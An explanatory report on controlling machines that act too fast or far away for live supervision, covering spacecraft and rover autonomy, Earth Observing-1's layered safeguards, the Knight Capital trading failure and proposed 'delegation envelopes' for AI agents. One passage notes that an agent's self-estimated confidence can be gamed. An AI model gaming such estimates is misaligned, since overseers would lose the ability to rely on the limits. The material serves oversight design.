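# Overseeing AI that acts too fast or too far away for humans to respond

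## Why live supervision fails at a distance or at high speed

Live oversight means that a human watches a system while it acts and can stop or correct it before harm is done. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does this, as does an operator in a power station's control room. The watcher needs enough time to notice the trouble, choose a remedy and apply it while it can still help. Some machines act too fast or too far away for that, so the people who run them control them by other means. Space agencies, oceanographers and trading firms have dealt with this problem for decades. More recently it has arisen with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account.

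Nobody can steer a spacecraft at Mars from Earth in real time, because radio signals take minutes to reach it, and hours to reach the outer planets. Controllers at the European Space Agency (ESA) instead send chains of commands that keep a craft going for days or even weeks, according to ESA's *Adventures in time and space*.

Autonomous underwater vehicles survey the deep sea and the underside of floating ice, where radio does not reach. In 2022 researchers programmed one called Ran to dive beneath the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica. It travelled more than 1,000 kilometres back and forth over 27 days, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

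High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell within microseconds (millionths of a second) of a change in price. Faulty programs make errors at the same speed, and in 2012 one cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

An AI agent breaks a user's goal into steps and carries them out, sometimes for many hours without further input. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that sorts a researcher's messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

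### Delay, silence, speed and volume

Signal delay is the plainest reason why supervision fails. A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions. When the Curiosity rover landed in August 2012, the delay was 13 minutes and 48 seconds. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that controllers of its Mars Express orbiter would learn of a fault 13 minutes after it happened, and even an immediate reply would take another 13 minutes to arrive. A faster computer or stronger transmitter can't shorten the delay, because the signal already travels at the speed of light. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Mars rovers, says the lag makes "joy-sticking" a rover impossible.

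Under water, the delay is shorter but the link carries much less data. Seawater absorbs radio waves, so vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at roughly 1,500 metres per second. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) gives the delay as distance divided by that speed, so a signal takes 20 seconds to reach a vehicle 30 kilometres away. Acoustic links can span tens of kilometres, but they carry only 1 to 10 kilobits per second, according to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on networks that join space, air, ground and sea. A one-megabyte photograph would take 13 minutes at the highest rate and more than two hours at the lowest. Small research vehicles send data even more slowly. The fleet in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) exchanges 30 bytes every 4 seconds, so the same photograph would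 take about 37 hours. Its lead vehicle polls the others in turn for status reports, and the human operator can send an order to abort the mission. The operator is supervising in a sense, but sees only a few numbers at intervals and nothing of the scene around the vehicle.

Contact can also fail completely, sometimes on a known date. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and hot gas from its outer atmosphere can corrupt radio commands. NASA announced it would have no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, while engineers were still trying to recover MAVEN, an orbiter that had stopped communicating earlier in December. Engineers prepare for such a gap by sending each spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out until contact resumes, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*. A vehicle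 under an ice shelf may send its operators nothing between departure and return. When Ran disappeared in Antarctica in 2024, the sign of trouble was that it did not appear at the programmed meeting point, according to *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* (2024).

In trading, a supervisor may sit a few metres from the machine, with a perfect connection, and still be too late. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal such as a light. A program that acts every ten microseconds can take 25,000 actions in that time, before the person has begun to think about what the signal means.

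Volume is a separate problem from speed. A person may have time to stop any single step of an AI agent's work but not to read all the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper with no measured count of actions per hour, but even a modest count can cause trouble. Suppose the secretary agent handles 30 items an hour and a careful check takes three minutes. Each hour of the agent's work then takes 90 minutes to check. After an eight-hour day the reviewer is 80 items behind, and the newest item will wait four hours for a first look. A single reviewer falls behind whenever a check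 takes longer on average than the time between actions. Reviewers who keep up under those conditions are probably skimming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

Physics limits live supervision of spacecraft and underwater vehicles, whereas the limits for AI agents are partly a matter of choice, because a company could make its agent stop and wait after every step. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive for the companies that deploy agents and can undermine the main reason for using them, which is that they work on their own.

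### Response lag and the harm estimate

One quantity covers all of these cases. Response lag is the time to notice a problem, decide what to do and get a command to the system:

response lag = detection time + decision time + command travel time

A rough estimate of the damage follows from it:

harm before intervention ≈ rate of harm × response lag

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has a maximum wheel speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, according to JPL. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If the rover started down a wrong path at full speed, operators on Earth would find out 20 minutes later (detection time), and their order to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive (command travel time). In those 2,400 seconds, the rover would travel about 101 metres.

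That figure is a minimum for this distance between the planets, because it assumes the engineers decide instantly. Half an hour of discussion would add another 76 metres. When Mars is closest to Earth, the signal's round trip falls to about eight minutes and the distance travelled to 20 metres.

Speed matters as much as delay. Perseverance averages around 110 metres an hour when it has to detect and avoid hazards by itself, or about 73 metres in the same 40 minutes. The older Curiosity rover must stop repeatedly to take and analyse pictures when it drives this way, so it manages 15 to 18 metres an hour and would cover 12 metres at most. Engineers who cannot shorten the delay can still make the machine act more slowly. The list of simple commands that a spacecraft receives before the Sun blocks contact seems to be an example.

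A weakness of the estimate is that it assumes harm builds up steadily. Trading losses often do, but a rover can drive safely for 90 metres and be lost in the next one. In 2009 Spirit, an earlier NASA rover, drove into a sand trap and never got out. For sudden harm, overseers need to know whether the hazard lies within the distance the machine covers during one response lag. Live oversight works only if the lag is shorter than the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the point of no return.

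### The five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how delay disrupts the control of remote arms and vehicles. One answer was "move and wait", in which the operator makes a small movement, waits to see the result, and then makes the next. This is safe but very slow. The Perseverance rover covered 411.7 metres in one drive in June 2025. If it had moved one metre at a time and waited 40 minutes for a signal's round trip after each step, the waiting alone would have taken more than 11 days.

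The other answer was supervisory control, in which a human gives a computer goals and instructions, and the computer handles the details on site using its own sensors and motors. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that this also helped when the link had no delay but the task required faster reactions than a distant operator could provide.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what the computer should do and when it should shut down, then instructs the computer by programming that plan into it (later accounts use "teach" instead of "instruct"). While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments, and intervenes to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency. Afterwards the supervisor learns from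 the experience to plan better.

These functions operate on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little or no delay. Intervening and giving new instructions form a slower one, and the loop from learning back to planning is the slowest. A response lag of 40 minutes therefore makes the fastest loop unworkable and severely impairs the middle one, but it hardly affects a cycle of planning and learning that takes a day or more. The loss is still serious, because intervention brings in the human when something outside the routine happens. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the belief of the time that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor handled such circumstances far better than any computer-based controller.

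When people can't monitor an action and intervene, they have to oversee it before and after it happens. JPL's rover teams show how this works beforehand. They study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, then send the plan and see the results later. For two drives in December 2025, they had Anthropic's AI model Claude draft the waypoints. The engineers reviewed the draft, made minor changes and ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

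Baum and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI agents. A person plans and teaches by writing the agent's task and constraints, and learns by inspecting logs afterwards. They argue for this shift because checking each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while watching only for broad patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible late. They also caution that Sheridan developed his account for physical systems in which it is clear whether the machine has done the right thing, and that this is unclear for much of an agent's work.

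### Three substitutes for watching

Operators have replaced live oversight with three main devices. One is the action envelope, the set of actions a system may take without asking, which its operators fix before it starts. The Perseverance rover has a simple one. Operators mark "keep-in" and "keep-out" areas for a drive, and the rover's software takes them into account as it chooses its own path around the rocks (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025). The rover has driven more than 90 per cent of its journey autonomously. In the harm estimate, an envelope lowers the rate of harm by ruling out the most dangerous actions.

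A delegated limit is a numerical cap on what a system may spend, send, change or risk without human approval. It limits the harm directly. If a trading program must halt once it has lost $100,000, the loss no longer depends on how quickly a person reacts, as long as the program counts its losses correctly and the halt works.

After-the-fact review means examining records once the actions are done, to correct, learn, deter or assign responsibility. It mainly affects the next run because it comes too late to prevent harm in the run under review, although it may allow people to reverse some of that harm.

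An envelope or a limit is only as good as the foresight of the people who set it, and researchers on AI agents disagree about how much people can foresee. Mitchell and colleagues hold that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, or every way it might fail, so someone has to assess its conduct while it runs. They want developers to build pauses and clearer displays that help people do this. Baum and colleagues put more weight on rules that people write beforehand, but those rules also specify when a person must step in. For instance, an agent that reaches a certain level of uncertainty must hand the decision to a person. This helps only if the agent can wait for the answer. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that once an agent has taken an irreversible step, even an emergency stop or an attempt to roll back its actions may achieve nothing.

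## Writing down in advance what the machine may do

Space agencies build a spacecraft's action envelope largely out of flight rules. A flight rule sets a condition for an activity, often with a number and a reason attached. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes how three NASA centres write and apply these rules. Engineers at the Johnson Space Center, which ran the Space Shuttle, began with a list of hazards. One was that exhaust from the shuttle's thrusters could damage the solar panels of the International Space Station during docking. The engineers turned it into a procedure (rotate the panels out of the way), a flight rule (verify that they are out of the way) and a point in the crew's training (check them before coming within 400 feet, about 120 metres). The rule set the angles of two American panels at 210 degrees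 and 150 degrees, with a tolerance of five degrees either way, so nobody had to debate during the approach what "out of the way" meant.

Other rules govern the order and combination of activities. Operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, had to keep the robotic arm folded whenever the wheels turned. After a drive, the arm had to stay still until the flight team confirmed it had room to move, because the rover might have stopped slightly away from the planned spot. A 2001 design for the rovers' software also covered pairs of activities. If a command arrived during another activity, the software could run both, refuse the new one, stop the old one, or hold the new one until the old one finished.

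Engineers check a plan against these rules before they send it. At JPL, they reuse stored command sequences that have already passed validation. If a sequence contains even one command that isn't normally part of it, they first run the unfamiliar part on a test copy of the spacecraft's systems. After transmission, they check the spacecraft's memory for corruption before the commands run. This procedure depends on people on Earth having the whole plan. Once software on the spacecraft writes its own plans, much of the checking has to happen on board.

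### The agent on Earth Observing-1

From 2003, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite carried an agent that planned its own observations. In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe how they designed it and what went wrong in flight. The agent analysed images on board, looked for changes in snow, water, ice or cloud, and could schedule more pictures of the same place without waiting for instructions. A satellite in low orbit can typically communicate with the ground about eight times a day, so the agent worked for hours at a time with nobody watching.

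The software had three layers that worked at different speeds. The top layer, a planner called CASPER, scheduled activities over tens of minutes. It used a model of the satellite's instruments, memory and power, and the constraints on each. When a new request conflicted with a constraint, CASPER kept changing the schedule and rechecking it until no conflicts remained. The middle layer, an executive called SCL, worked over seconds. It expanded each planned activity into individual commands and checked the constraints again before issuing them.

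The satellite's flight software formed the bottom layer and could reject a dangerous command from any source, including a human operator. A gateway between the executive and the flight software let operators block the agent's commands or shut the agent down.

Specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems listed the hazards that the agent might create. For each hazard, the team then looked for a safeguard at every level, including the human operations staff. Two of the hazards show how this worked:

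| Level | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Sunlight damages exposed instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Find the "off" command that follows each "on" command and check the time between them | Check where the satellite is pointing whenever the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only for times when the covers are closed |
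| Executive | Times the instrument and turns it off if it has been on too long | Blocks the commands for a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down if it has been on too long | Puts the satellite into safe mode, a protective holding state, if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

The time limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion, an instrument that splits light into many narrow bands, and 60 minutes for the Advanced Land Imager. The flight software also measured heat directly and, according to Hayden and Tumer, shut Hyperion down if part of its electronics stayed above 55°C for more than three consecutive readings. Measuring temperature can reveal an error that a timer misses, such as a time limit set too high. The threshold for the second hazard was an angle of 30 degrees from the Sun.

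The planner's safeguards applied to the intended schedule, while the lower layers responded to the satellite's actual condition and so could catch faults that checking the schedule would miss, such as an "off" command that failed to take effect. But the layers weren't fully independent. The models in the planner and the executive drew on the same documents, so one mistake in a document could have affected both. Tran and colleagues also acknowledged that the flight software's protection wasn't foolproof, and they tried to keep the agent from ever having to rely on it.

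The executive made three checks around each command, using data that arrived four times a second. It verified that the satellite was in the required state before sending the command and confirmed just after that the command had arrived. It then checked for the expected effect once enough time had passed for the command to work. If a check failed, the executive could wait or try again. If the command still failed, the planner could revise the rest of the schedule.

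### How engineers found the rules

The team first read reports of earlier observations to list the activities the agent would need. They took constraints, such as the 19-minute limit, from a formal operations document and the satellite operators' spreadsheets. They also consulted the list of conditions that triggered the flight software's alarms, reasoning that acceptable operations should never set one off.

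Documents can leave out things that experienced human planners know. The team therefore had the new planner produce commands for observations that the satellite had already made, and compared them with the commands that people had sent. A difference in the order of two commands might reveal a constraint missing from the model. The team made a similar comparison with telemetry, the measurements that the satellite had sent back during those observations. They corrected the model and repeated the comparison several times, until the results matched. Operations staff then reviewed the model line by line.

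This method depends on a good record of the same machine doing the same kind of work, and it can only recover precautions that show up in that record. If no earlier observation had come near a particular hazard, the old commands would include no precaution against it.

### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies from 2004 and 2005. In each, the software held back or repeated an action that was in fact safe.

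On 1 April 2004, the agent was supposed to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, copy the image into memory and analyse it twice. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code stopped the executive from confirming it. The planner had already committed to the first analysis, which was due immediately, and couldn't withdraw it. The executive, which reacts faster than the planner, blocked that analysis because the copying appeared to have failed. The second analysis was an hour away, so the planner had time to remove it from the schedule. There was no real danger this time, but the engineers suggested confirming each step from several measurements instead of one.

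On 15 July 2004, the agent failed to start sending its stored images to Earth. A rule required the radio's voltage and current to be at the right level before the radio came on, but those readings were meaningless while it was off. Ground tests had missed the mistake because the test equipment had no radio and always showed the values for one that was on. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the engineers later deleted the rule. Another rule protected the images that day by allowing the agent to erase the recorder only after a successful transmission, so the executive blocked the command to erase them.

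The anomaly of 31 January 2005 arose from an unscheduled contact several hours earlier, for which operators had turned the radio on themselves. The planner's next contact included a step to turn the radio on, and its model required the radio to be off before that step. The planner resolved the conflict by deleting the contact. The operators turned the radio off when they finished, but by then the deleted contact was too close for the planner to restore it safely. The engineers removed this constraint too, after deciding that doing so posed no risk to the satellite.

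On 26 February 2005, the executive commanded an instrument cover to close, detected no sign that it had, and sent the command again. The cover had closed the first time, but the processor was too overloaded to record the change. Repeating the command did no harm because the cover was already closed, but an agent that repeated a payment for the same reason would do a lot of harm.

The most common errors were mistakes in the model, which were hard to find in advance because the mission had no realistic test copy of the satellite. Two of the four remedies were to delete a rule. This is weak evidence that the envelope was too strict overall, because operators soon notice a rule that is too strict, when an image or a contact goes missing, but may not notice that a rule is absent until something breaks.

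A sound rule can also forbid a safe action. One of the satellite's monitors reacted when the satellite began to turn towards the Sun with its covers open. That turn was harmless in the Earth's shadow, so when operators needed it there they switched the monitor off and back on afterwards, according to Hayden and Tumer. This gave them flexibility but briefly left the satellite with one safeguard fewer.

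### The Remote Agent and the command that never came

NASA had already let software plan and run part of a mission in May 1999, on a probe called Deep Space 1. Operators gave the Remote Agent goals for a period of time, and it worked out the commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* how they persuaded a cautious mission team to allow this. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the agent completely. They reasoned that it could then endanger the probe only by using too much memory, processing power or transmission capacity, or by issuing improper commands. They tested the first danger by making the agent consume those resources on purpose. To check for improper commands, engineers reviewed logs of the commands it issued in test runs, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

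The team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of testing. As the flight approached, they became reluctant to fix any more, because each repair changed software that had already passed its tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes. The team often left a bug in place and restricted the agent's tasks to avoid triggering it. The mission's managers added their own restrictions. They prohibited the agent from switching off a camera, and limited it to about 12 hours of ion engine thrust instead of about four days, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid.

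The experiment began on 17 May. The next morning, the team realised the agent had not ordered the engine to stop when it should have. Two parts of its executive were stuck waiting for each other. The fault depended on which part reached a certain point first, and it had not appeared in thousands of such races on the ground. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team used simple commands to gather information about the fault and then ended the run, with about 70 per cent of their objectives complete.

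The team soon wrote a repair, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they accepted a new six-hour plan that the team had designed and tested overnight. The managers judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. When the plan ran on 21 May, another unexpected problem interrupted the engine's start-up, but the agent still completed the remaining objectives.

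Checking each command against the flight rules could not have caught the first fault, because the fault was a missing command. Rules that limit how long a condition may last are needed for that, and Earth Observing-1 had several. For example, its flight software turned the thrusters off if they had been on for more than 24 seconds, even if the agent had not sent a command to do so.

### An AI plan with human approval

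The Perseverance drives for which Claude drafted the waypoints, 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, were the first on Mars that an AI had planned. They used a more cautious arrangement than either of those experiments, because Claude worked on Earth with no control over the rover, and JPL's engineers decided what to send. (The rover does have a separate onboard planner, which makes some scheduling decisions on the spot, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.)

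The engineers gave Claude information from years of driving the rover. The model examined orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised it, according to Anthropic. It then wrote the commands in the specialised language the rover's planners use.

The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, partly to confirm that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. JPL says the AI planned the route without input from human route planners, but people adjusted it before transmission. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the rover's drivers divided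 that part of the route more finely.

That correction shows why human review is still needed even when there are many automatic checks. A simulation tests a plan against the information it contains, and here the reviewers had a better view of the ground. The two drives are still a small sample, totalling 456 metres, or about 1 per cent of the more than 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by 11 October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). They show that the arrangement can work, but give little evidence of how often Claude would draft a dangerous route or how often reviewers would miss one.

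### A formal definition of the envelope

Flight rules suit a machine with a known set of commands. Rules are harder to write for an office agent that reads requests in ordinary language, because whether it may act depends partly on what the request means. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope" for such cases. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

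They count an action as more than its content. It also includes the person or system acting, the tool and the time, so an agent may have permission to draft a message but not to send it. An action *a* from the set of available actions *A* belongs to the envelope *D* if it meets four conditions:

D = { a ∈ A : semantic(a) and evidentiary(a) and procedural(a) and institutional(a) }

The semantic condition is that the action fits what the user asked for. The evidentiary condition is that the action is based on acceptable, current information. The procedural condition covers the method and tools, and the institutional condition covers authority. An agent may act alone inside the envelope. It must ask at the boundary, and it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing outside the envelope.

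In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The new flight must arrive before the meeting and be in the same cabin class. The agent must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It must check the policy before it searches for flights, and it may act alone only if the trip is domestic and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those conditions, it can place a temporary hold on a fare and draft a notification, but it can't buy the ticket without approval.

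Often nobody can be certain that all four conditions hold. The second version of the definition therefore uses a probability, and demands more confidence for more serious actions:

D = { a ∈ A : Pr(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a)) }

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as severity rises. For example, a company might require 90 per cent confidence for holding a fare and 99.9 per cent for buying a ticket. If the four conditions are independent and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent, so the agent could hold the fare but not buy the ticket. To buy the ticket, it would need about 99.975 per cent on each condition.

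The weak point is the source of those probabilities. Earth Observing-1 could measure minutes, degrees and temperatures, but an AI travel agent has to estimate whether it has understood a sentence, and the estimate may come from the same kind of model that misread it. Armesto and Kolb concede that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. One test they propose is to reword a request without changing its meaning and measure how much the set of permitted actions changes. They also stress that an action inside the envelope only satisfies the policy in force, which may itself be harmful.

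### Missing hazards and harmful sequences

An envelope can fail because it leaves out a hazard. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its software shut the engine off 40 metres above the ground, according to Hayden and Tumer. The software relied on a touchdown sensor, which had given a false signal as the landing legs unfolded. No one had implemented the requirement to ignore the sensor at that stage, and the software didn't check the signal against the altitude.

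One defence is to list what a machine may do instead of what it may not, so that any action its designers overlooked is forbidden. Earth Observing-1's planner worked partly this way, since it could schedule only the activities in its model. But a permitted action can still do harm in circumstances the designers didn't foresee. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut off its engines at touchdown, but it probably did so moments too early, while it was still descending.

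An envelope can also fail when every step is permitted and the combination is harmful. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft payment instructions and also lets the same employee approve payments. It may still forbid that person from doing both for one payment, because the second step is meant to be a check on the first. A system that tests each step separately would allow the pair. The formal remedy is an extra condition, G, on the whole sequence:

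D* = { (a₁, …, aₖ) : every step is permitted and G(a₁, …, aₖ) holds }

The condition G can cover the order of the steps, who carries them out, their combined risk and whether anyone can undo them. The checker needs a record of what has already happened to apply it. The rule that stopped Earth Observing-1 from erasing its images before sending them and the rule about the rovers' arms were both conditions of this kind.

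It is hard to know which sequences to forbid. A machine with 100 permitted actions has 10,000 possible ordered pairs and a million sequences of three. The rover engineers could work through pairs of activities in a table, but this soon becomes impractical for longer sequences. JPL avoids much of the problem by reusing validated command sequences, which engineers approve as a whole. An agent that composes new sequences for each task lacks that protection, so someone has to write general conditions to replace it.

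## Hard limits on money, quantity and speed in trading

A trading firm can use a general condition, such as a limit on a running total, instead of listing every sequence of orders that could ruin it. This works because most of the harm adds up in dollars or shares, and a computer can keep the sum. The firm sets delegated limits, and software checks each order against them just before it leaves the firm.

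### One order's path to the exchange

Suppose a trading program generates an order to buy 300 shares at $20 each, worth $6,000 in total. Firms arrange their checks differently, and the settings here are invented, but the order would typically go through the following ones.

The software first compares the order's price with the market price. If the stock trades at $20 and the firm allows 5 per cent either way (a "price collar"), the software accepts any price from $19 to $21, but it would block the order if a slipped decimal point turned $20 into $200. It then checks the order's size and value. This order is well within a maximum of 10,000 shares and $250,000. Next, the software looks for duplicates, such as several orders for the same stock, quantity and price within a second, which may mean the program is repeating itself. It also counts messages, meaning every new order, change and cancellation,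 and blocks a program that sends too many in a short time.

The last check concerns the total. The software adds the new order to the firm's existing position and to the orders it has sent that haven't yet traded:

current position + outstanding orders + new order ≤ limit

If the firm holds $1,700,000 of stock, has $296,000 of orders outstanding and has set its limit at $2 million, a new $6,000 order would bring the total to $2,002,000. The software rejects the order, even though it passed every earlier check. If the software ignored outstanding orders, it would count only $1,706,000 and let the order through.

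Exchanges also run their own checks. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second. But an exchange sees only the orders it receives, and a firm may be sending orders to several exchanges at once.

### The Market Access Rule

Until 2011, some brokers in the United States let hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity code, without going through the broker's checks. This was known as "naked" access. It saved time, but the broker, which was legally responsible for the trades, might not know about them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each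 for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

That document introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which ended naked access. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The thresholds must cover each customer's total and the broker's own total. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that fall outside set price or size limits, whether individually or in combination over a short period. Other controls block customers from trading securities that are off limits to them and keep unauthorised people off the system. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

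The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. The one exception is that a broker may assign specific regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker can't assign the financial checks, and it remains responsible for the whole system. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

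The rule specifies no numbers. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, so each firm has to choose its own limits and defend them if something goes wrong.

These requirements have so far survived the current round of deregulation. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the Order Protection Rule, also called the trade-through rule. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) describes this as potentially one of the most significant changes to the American stock market's structure in two decades. The Market Access Rule mentions the Order Protection Rule in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the proposal includes conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

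### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs went wrong about a year after the Market Access Rule began to apply to it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

The program, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

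In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, so the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

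The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders in rapid succession because Power Peg no longer had a count showing when a parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but that information did not reach SMARS.

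Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one account. The account also held trades from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders began to activate it there too.

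In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

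Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, as the SEC (2013) announced.

A second person checking eight servers could have prevented all this, but Knight had already had a warning about depending on such precautions. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Firms can't foresee every installation error, so they need a limit that works whatever the cause.

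### What a cap would have saved

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.46 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them. At the average rate, SMARS would have passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

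A firm-wide cap would have allowed through the amount of the cap plus whatever accumulated before the system stopped:

position at the stop = cap + $2.46 million × reaction time in seconds

The loss was about 6.9 per cent of the unwanted positions. Applying the same percentage to smaller positions gives the following estimates, with the loss in brackets:

| Cap | Orders stop automatically | Stop after 5 seconds | Stop after 1 minute | Stop after 5 minutes |
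|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million ($0.1 million) | $14 million ($1 million) | $150 million ($10 million) | $741 million ($51 million) |
| $50 million | $50 million ($3.5 million) | $62 million ($4.3 million) | $198 million ($14 million) | $789 million ($55 million) |
| $500 million | $500 million ($35 million) | $512 million ($35 million) | $648 million ($45 million) | $1,239 million ($86 million) |

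A loose cap with an automatic stop works better than a very tight cap that relies on a person who takes five minutes to respond. The $500 million cap with an automatic stop would have limited the loss to about $35 million, compared with $51 million for the $2 million cap with a five-minute response. Even the five-minute response would have been much better than what happened.

These figures are rough, and those for one and five minutes may be too high because the positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty. Each cap is also the amount left under a limit after Knight's normal trading. If that trading already used $400 million of a $500 million limit, the fault could have added only $100 million. However, a firm of Knight's size could hardly have operated under a firm-wide limit of $2 million.

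### Totals, whole firms and separate checkers

Limits on single orders would have done little at Knight. The average trade was for about 100 shares, which no sensible size limit would block. The number of trades did the damage, at nearly 1,500 a second. In general, the most that a single-order limit can guarantee is:

largest possible total = maximum order value × orders per second × seconds

A program that sends 1,000 orders a second could send $250 million of orders every second without breaking the $250,000 per-order limit from the earlier example. A message limit slows this down, but only a cap on the total value of its orders stops it.

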